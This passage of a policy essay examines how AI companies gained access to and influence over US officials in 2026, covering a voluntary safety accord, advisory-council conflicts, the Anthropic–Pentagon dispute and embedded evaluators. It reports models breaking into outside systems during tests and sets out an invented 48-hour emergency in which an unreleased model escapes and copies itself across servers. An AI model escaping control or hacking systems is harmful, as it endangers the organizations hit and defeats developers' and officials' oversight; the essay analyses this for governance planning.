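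Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for his company xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

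Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes one page of text and one page of signatures. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
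4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

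The White House then created a task force to follow up. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on October 4 that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. By mid-October it had told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it met the six companies, and the White House published the first deadlines. (It listed SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.)

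By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The promise about the board is weaker, since the statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

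The six companies clearly had access to the president. They met with him and agreed to supervise themselves, and they will hire their own auditors. But the accord is poor evidence that access weakened the rules, because Trump had opposed binding rules since his first day in office and would probably have preferred a voluntary agreement regardless of who attended. The accord was also more open than the August framework, since Trump posted its full text online.

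The accord may matter more to companies that did not sign it than to those that did. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress does so, smaller developers will have to follow standards that their largest competitors wrote.

### Investors and executives on the science council

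The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology gives the president advice and recommendations. Sacks has co-chaired it with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted one scientist among the first 13 appointees. The other 12 were technology executives and venture capitalists. Several have large interests in AI:

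| Member | Position | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures | 449 AI investments in his financial disclosure |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The firm has at least 125 AI investments, including OpenAI |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | Google develops the Gemini models |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz | Senior executives of Oracle | Oracle builds data centers with OpenAI |
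| Michael Dell | Head of Dell Technologies | Dell sold $30 billion of AI servers in a year |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use |

Sacks also disclosed that he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments when he joined the administration. The sales reduced one conflict of interest, but the AI holdings remained.

These are conflicts of interest, but they do not show that the council changed any policy. It can only make recommendations, and the best-documented case of influence, the call from Sacks in May, did not go through the council. Similarly, the bankers on the New York Fed's board in 2008 could have called officials even without their seats.

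Huang is a good example. He said in a podcast interview that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed access to the president, and that officials were "always available" when he did. Two later events look suspicious at first:

- On December 3, 2025, Huang urged lawmakers to oppose a bill that would let states regulate AI. A week later Trump signed an order against state AI laws.
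- In late July 2026 Huang, who favors open models, met Trump and Lutnick, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The following week officials presented a framework that left open models alone.

The first is weak evidence because, as the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) notes, the administration had already failed twice to block state laws through Congress. The second is more suggestive, but the reports do not describe what Huang discussed at those meetings, and officials may have seen little point in restricting models that anyone can already download.

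### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself made one of the year's most important decisions about access to AI. It did not release Mythos Preview to the public, because hackers could have used the model to attack banks, hospitals and other vital services. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions so they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Kahn describes the group as makers of software that much of the internet and other critical infrastructure depends on.

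The danger was real, although outsiders disagree about its size. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The security reason also explains why the recipients were large. If a company whose operating system runs on a million hospital computers finds a flaw, it can protect all of them with a single update, while a hospital that had the model could protect only itself. But a short list leaves other organizations less prepared. The June order addresses this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including powerful models where appropriate.

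Nothing in Kahn's account suggests that Anthropic favored its friends. A proper test would compare the recipients with companies that had equally important software and asked for the model but didn't get it, which would require Anthropic's list of requests. The recipients gained an advantage over competitors without the model, so the selection deserves outside scrutiny even if every recipient was a sensible choice.

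According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House also blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, on national security grounds. By then, OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, with a less restricted group of partners. Kahn writes that the government did not examine the growth of OpenAI's program as closely. One possible reason is that Mythos came first and was somewhat more powerful. Another is that Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration.

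### When bad relations decide

The quarrel began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

On February 27 OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said contained the same protections that Anthropic had sought. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. But many people, including some OpenAI employees, doubted the company's claim. If OpenAI's terms were looser, the difference between the contracts is enough to explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently, without any appeal to personal relations.

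Judges have reached conflicting conclusions. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

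The California ruling is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a company's relations with officials affected how they treated it, because a court examined the dispute and found retaliation. The appeals ruling weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it, since a designation can have a valid security reason and still come from angry officials. It is evidence of hostility toward one company rather than favoritism toward its rivals, although the rivals may benefit.

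The government also treated Anthropic's later models more harshly than OpenAI's. In June it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had improved their security. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. The comparison is limited because officials stepped in after Anthropic's launch but before OpenAI's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called such case-by-case control "opaque and essentially lawless", as Frazier and Rozenshtein note.

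Yet Anthropic was never shut out. Officials asked for its comments on the draft framework in the summer and invited it to the August briefing. Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", signed the accord at the White House four days after the appeals court had ruled against his company. An agreement on the most powerful models would have meant little without one of their leading makers, so Anthropic's importance explains its inclusion better than friendship does. Microsoft had no comparable quarrel and also attended the August briefing, but it was not among the six signers. A company's standing with the president can evidently change within months, so it would be a poor basis for cooperation in an emergency.

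## Would an AI emergency run by a small circle have the same problems?

An AI emergency might begin when thieves steal a model that is very good at hacking, or when a model escapes its developer's control and copies itself onto other computers. A few officials and executives might then have to decide within days which companies may keep running their models and whom to warn. No government has yet managed an AI emergency on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, so the best available method is to ask which conditions made personal ties matter in 2008 and whether an AI emergency would share them.

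### Speed, discretion, expertise and secrecy

Some AI emergencies would be at least as urgent as a failing bank, because a model that copies itself from one computer to another could spread overnight. But if a developer finds during training that a new model can help people make biological weapons, it can stop the training and keep the model on its own computers while officials decide what to do. Lehman could not tell its lenders to stop withdrawing money. A pause is expensive but reversible, so officials would often be able to give themselves more time, as long as nobody outside the company has a copy of the model.

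Officials would also have wide discretion, though for a different reason. In 2008 the Federal Reserve's discretion came from a vague law that gave it the power to lend. The United States has no settled emergency law for AI, and in 2026 officials relied on voluntary agreements and on laws written for other purposes, such as export controls. An official who cannot order a shutdown has to persuade the company's chief executive, so their relationship matters more.

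China has gone further in its written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A separate emergency law sets out four phases, from preparation to recovery. But much of the technical work of applying these phases to AI remains undone, so officials might still have to improvise.

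AI developers would have a bigger advantage in expertise than the banks had. The New York Fed could hire BlackRock to value AIG's securities because several firms knew the same markets. When a model misbehaves, its developer has the model, the records of what it did and the staff who trained it, and an outside expert can do little without them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agencies that oversee it, is more likely where innovation is fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), Legal Theory Blog's summary of an article by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti and her co-author Anne Bellon, adds that agencies depend on technology companies for digital infrastructure, so officials might have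 to use a developer's own software to investigate it.

An AI emergency would also give officials better reasons for secrecy than a bank rescue does. A rumor about a bank does little harm once a rescue has worked. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw stay dangerous until engineers have fixed every affected system, and a description of how to train a powerful model could help criminals for years. These reasons do not apply to the names of the people on a call or to most of what they decided, and officials could usually publish both within days.

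### How an AI emergency would differ from 2008

The government would probably not pay anyone, which would remove one major cause of public anger. But permission to operate can be worth as much as cash. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a day from their models, and officials suspend one of them for three weeks. That developer loses $2.1 billion in sales, more than a 2 percent haircut would have cost all of AIG's trading partners combined. Its competitor picks up many of the lost customers, and that gain does not appear in the government's accounts.

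AI developers also have less reason to protect one another than the big banks did in 2008. The banks owed each other money, so the collapse of one threatened the rest, whereas an AI developer could profit from a competitor's suspension. A competitor in the group would therefore probably question the affected company's story. But that competitor would also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, and officials without experts of their own could not tell whether it was doing so. The companies might also all make a claim that suits them, such as that a general pause would let China catch up.

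Some mistakes in an AI emergency would be permanent. The Federal Reserve got its AIG loans back, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. This strengthens the case for calling insiders quickly, since officials cannot hold hearings while a model spreads, but it also makes overlooking an objection more harmful. A sensible compromise is for officials to rely on whoever is available when taking steps they can reverse, such as a temporary suspension, and to hear from outsiders before taking any they cannot.

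### Who might get favors

Officials could favor a developer by letting it keep training or releasing models while its competitors have to stop, or by helping it get scarce computing power. Defenders might suddenly need huge numbers of AI chips to search software for flaws, and somebody would have to decide whose work to interrupt. Google and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest in that decision because they rent out computing power and also develop AI.

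An early warning might be the most valuable favor, because a company that hears about a flaw on Saturday can repair its systems before criminals learn of it on Monday. Suppliers in Britain's priority lane for protective equipment similarly gained most of their advantage from getting an answer sooner.

Favoritism would be harder to detect than it was in TARP, where researchers could compare hundreds of banks. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and their models and safeguards differ, so officials could nearly always find a technical reason for treating two of them differently. An investigator could not test that reason with statistics and would need a record of what officials knew when they decided.

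### What an AI insider network might overlook

People who understand frontier models come from a small number of universities and companies. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on AI regulation, notes that people qualified to work for a regulator often have an industry background and network, and warns that this can lead to groupthink about the risks, but it does not test the claim. The history of the Federal Reserve and the IMF before 2008 suggests that shared training could cause groupthink even among people who barely know one another.

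Experts may also own shares in the companies they advise on. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this among public officials. The study listed 27 ways in which companies gain influence over AI rules, such as lobbying, private meetings and paying for research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Ten of the 249 instances it found involved prominent people who moved between government and industry, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

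The total of 249 does not measure how often companies capture their regulators, because Birhane and colleagues also count cases in which a company ignored a privacy or copyright law, which need not involve any influence over officials. Two researchers labeled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles they chose no mechanism in common until they had discussed it. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The study is most useful as a list of mechanisms to look for, since the researchers say it is descriptive and cannot show whether any of them changed a rule.

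It also shows that one of the most common arguments companies and officials used was that regulation would make a country fall behind in the AI race. If everyone on an emergency call already believes this, they may dismiss a general pause without examining it, much as officials in 2008 told themselves that they had only two options for AIG.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, nine mentioned managing the information that officials receive, and seven mentioned officials deferring to high-status people, a form of cultural capture. These are opinions, but agenda-setting and information management seem especially dangerous in an emergency, because officials would first hear about the problem from the company that caused it.

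### Would the public accept the decisions?

Most Americans already distrust AI. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 60 percent said they distrusted it somewhat or fully. In a March 2026 poll by NBC News, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 39 percent of Americans think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 75 to 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand.

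These polls measured attitudes toward the technology, not toward the companies or officials who would manage an emergency. Someone can distrust AI and still trust the government to restrain it. A more relevant figure is the 80 percent of US adults who want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows development. Most people therefore seem to want public rules, although the question did not cover private decisions in a crisis.

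After OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, the number of people deleting the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent overnight. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so OpenAI did not necessarily lose a large share of its users. But the jump shows how quickly customers can react to a private agreement between a company and the government when they doubt the company's description of it.

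Officials who concealed an AI emergency might face more anger than the New York Fed did over AIG. The secrecy about AIG's trading partners cost most people nothing directly. In an AI emergency, a hospital might lose its patient records because officials had told only large companies about a flaw. Its patients would have a much stronger complaint, and finding out later would not undo the harm.

### An invented emergency over 48 hours

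At 6 p.m. on a Friday, engineers at an imaginary developer called Alder discover that one of its unreleased models has escaped. The model used a previously unknown flaw in common server software to copy itself onto other organizations' computers.

| Hour | What happens | Where a problem could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder shuts down the original model. | Alder may delay telling anyone until it has a better story. |
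| 3 | Alder's chief executive phones a White House official she knows. | The official hears only Alder's account, and the agency with the right experts may hear nothing. |
| 8 | Five officials hold a call with the heads of three developers. | Most of them have worked for AI companies or own shares in one. Nobody represents the organizations that use the software. |
| 12 | The group secretly warns the software's maker and several cloud companies. | The list may reflect whose phone numbers the officials have. |
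| 20 | Alder says that its competitor Birch trained a model in the same way. Birch refuses to suspend it. | Officials cannot check either claim and may believe the executive they know better. |
| 30 | Engineers need more chips to hunt for copies of the model. | A cloud company may take the chips from its competitors' projects and spare its own. |
| 36 | Alder says it has fixed the problem and asks to restart. Independent evaluators in its offices have doubts. | The group is tired and wants to finish, and nobody has invited the evaluators to the call. |
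| 48 | Officials publish a warning about the flaw. | They leave out who took part and who got the secret warning. |

The warning at hour 12 shows how hard it can be to tell favoritism from good judgment. Suppose the escaped copies break into 2 percent of the remaining vulnerable computers every hour, and an organization needs six hours to protect its computers after a warning. For a cloud company that hears at hour 12, the chance of losing any one computer from then on is

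1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.11, or 11 percent.

An organization that hears at hour 48 stays exposed for 42 hours from the same starting point, so its chance is

1 − 0.98⁴² = 0.57, or 57 percent.

Officials could instead warn everyone at hour 12. But criminals would then learn of the flaw too, and might double the rate of break-ins to 4 percent an hour. Everyone would face a risk of

1 − 0.96⁶ = 0.22, or 22 percent.

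With these numbers, the secret warning saves more computers only if the companies that receive it run more than about 77 percent of the vulnerable ones. Officials could defend a list based on a test like this much more easily than a list of companies whose executives they happened to know, even if the two lists turned out to be similar.

Alder's chief executive gives her account at hour 3, and everyone who joins later starts from it. If she has misunderstood how the model escaped, the officials may spend a day hunting for copies in the wrong place. A second technical opinion would be far more useful at hour 8 than at hour 36.

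### Contacts, capture and emergency plans

AI policy writers disagree about how to prepare for such a weekend, and some want officials to build relationships with the companies now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends "robust non-public information sharing between AI labs and key government officials", a government team to assess models, and prepared responses to specific scenarios. Officials lacked such information about Lehman in 2008. An official who already understood Alder's models could have asked better questions at hour 3.

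Critics of industry influence think AI companies are already too close to government. Birhane and colleagues want policy makers to treat capture itself as an emergency. Drawing on campaigns against tobacco companies, they point to binding rules for meetings between government and industry and a clear separation of public and private interests. The complaint also comes from the political right, where Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the big companies do not need to capture AI regulation because they created it. Neither criticism helps an official decide whom to call at hour 3, when only the developer knows what happened, but both are good reasons to limit what the developer may decide.

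Others worry about concentrating power in one place. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, partly because frontier AI developers could gain great influence over it even without corruption. Lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies also have interests to defend against AI. *Both eyes open* suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public agency. That arrangement might work in ordinary times, but several private regulators would struggle to agree over a weekend whether Birch must suspend its model. The danger of concentrated power is a better argument for making emergency powers expire automatically than for having nobody in charge.

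A fourth group wants formal plans. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) borrows from other industries where security is critical and proposes three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe. Any event that weakens one of the claims counts as an incident.
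2. The developer promptly reports each incident to a government agency, which coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
3. The agency investigates the causes and can require all relevant developers to strengthen their security.

If Alder had claimed that its model could not break out of a test environment, it would have to report the escape at once to an agency rather than to a friend. The third phase would also help with the dispute over Birch, because the agency could order every developer to fix the same weakness.

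The proposal has two gaps. A developer that writes vague claims will have few incidents to report, so someone outside the company needs to review the claims. The developer also has to write the case only before releasing a model to the public, so the developer in the scenario, whose model was unreleased, would not yet have had to write one. Other researchers have begun to plan for such events, in works such as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026).

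Personal contacts and formal plans are compatible. A plan can list whom to call by job title, so that it still works after an election or a quarrel, and regular exercises can build trust among the people who hold those jobs. The disagreement is over the role insiders should have after the first call. They are essential for explaining what a model did, but the events of 2008 and Britain's experience in 2020 give little reason to let them also choose who gets help.

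### Rules for the people on the call

Strict recusal rules could leave an emergency call without anyone who understands the technology, because so many experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Separating advice from decisions would be more practical. Alder's engineers could answer questions and leave before officials decide whether Alder may restart. Officials with shares in AI companies could name a deputy in advance, so they wouldn't have to seek an ethics waiver in the middle of a crisis, as Paulson did in 2008.

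Keeping a log of contacts would take very little time, since one person can note who called, what they asked for and what reasons officials gave. Paulson's calendars had no such detail about his calls with Goldman, so no one could tell from them whether he had acted improperly. In the scenario, a log would have made the officials think about how to explain whom they contacted, though it would not have stopped them from warning their friends first.

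Officials should disclose what happened in stages. They could name the participants and describe the main decisions within a week, then publish technical details once engineers have fixed the flaw. They should set the dates beforehand, because people managing an emergency can always find a reason to wait. If they want more time, an independent reviewer could decide whether publication would still help attackers or would only embarrass someone.

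Outside critics need security clearances before an emergency, because background investigations take too long to complete once it starts. Experiments on group decisions suggest choosing people who sincerely disagree with the prevailing view. For AI, this could mean one expert who thinks officials exaggerate the danger and another who thinks they underestimate it, neither of whom owns shares in an AI developer. Because the government grants the clearances, it could quietly leave out its harshest critics. Letting a body outside the administration, such as a congressional committee, nominate some of the outside critics would help.

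### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. The company compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

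A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
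| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
| Can the evaluator say how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case for on-site evaluators is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model only shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while employees use the model inside the company. Alder's model escaped at that stage, so a test shortly before release would have come too late.

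Evaluators with access to a company's private data can publicly disagree with the company on questions that outsiders could not judge. METR did so in one of its first reports, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

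The public still has to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that evidence had been redacted. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not check whether METR had chosen the right one.

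OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. It also quotes a rule that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. These are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

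Independence from the company matters as much as access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. There are also few qualified evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it spot a danger common to both, but anything METR missed would affect oversight of both companies.

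Comparing evaluators to bank examiners is less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended. According to the New York Fed's own 2009 review, its examiners who worked among bankers became too deferential. Rotating evaluators between companies might reduce that danger. Bank examiners also act for a government agency that can give banks orders, whereas METR can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic shut down a model.

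Evaluators on site could still be very useful in an emergency, because they would be the only outsiders who already knew the developer's systems. In the scenario, they could have corrected Alder's account at hour 3 or explained their doubts at hour 36. To do this, they would need a direct line to the officials in charge and permission to use it without asking the company. Transluce's published terms let it take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings, but the terms do not mention a government agency.
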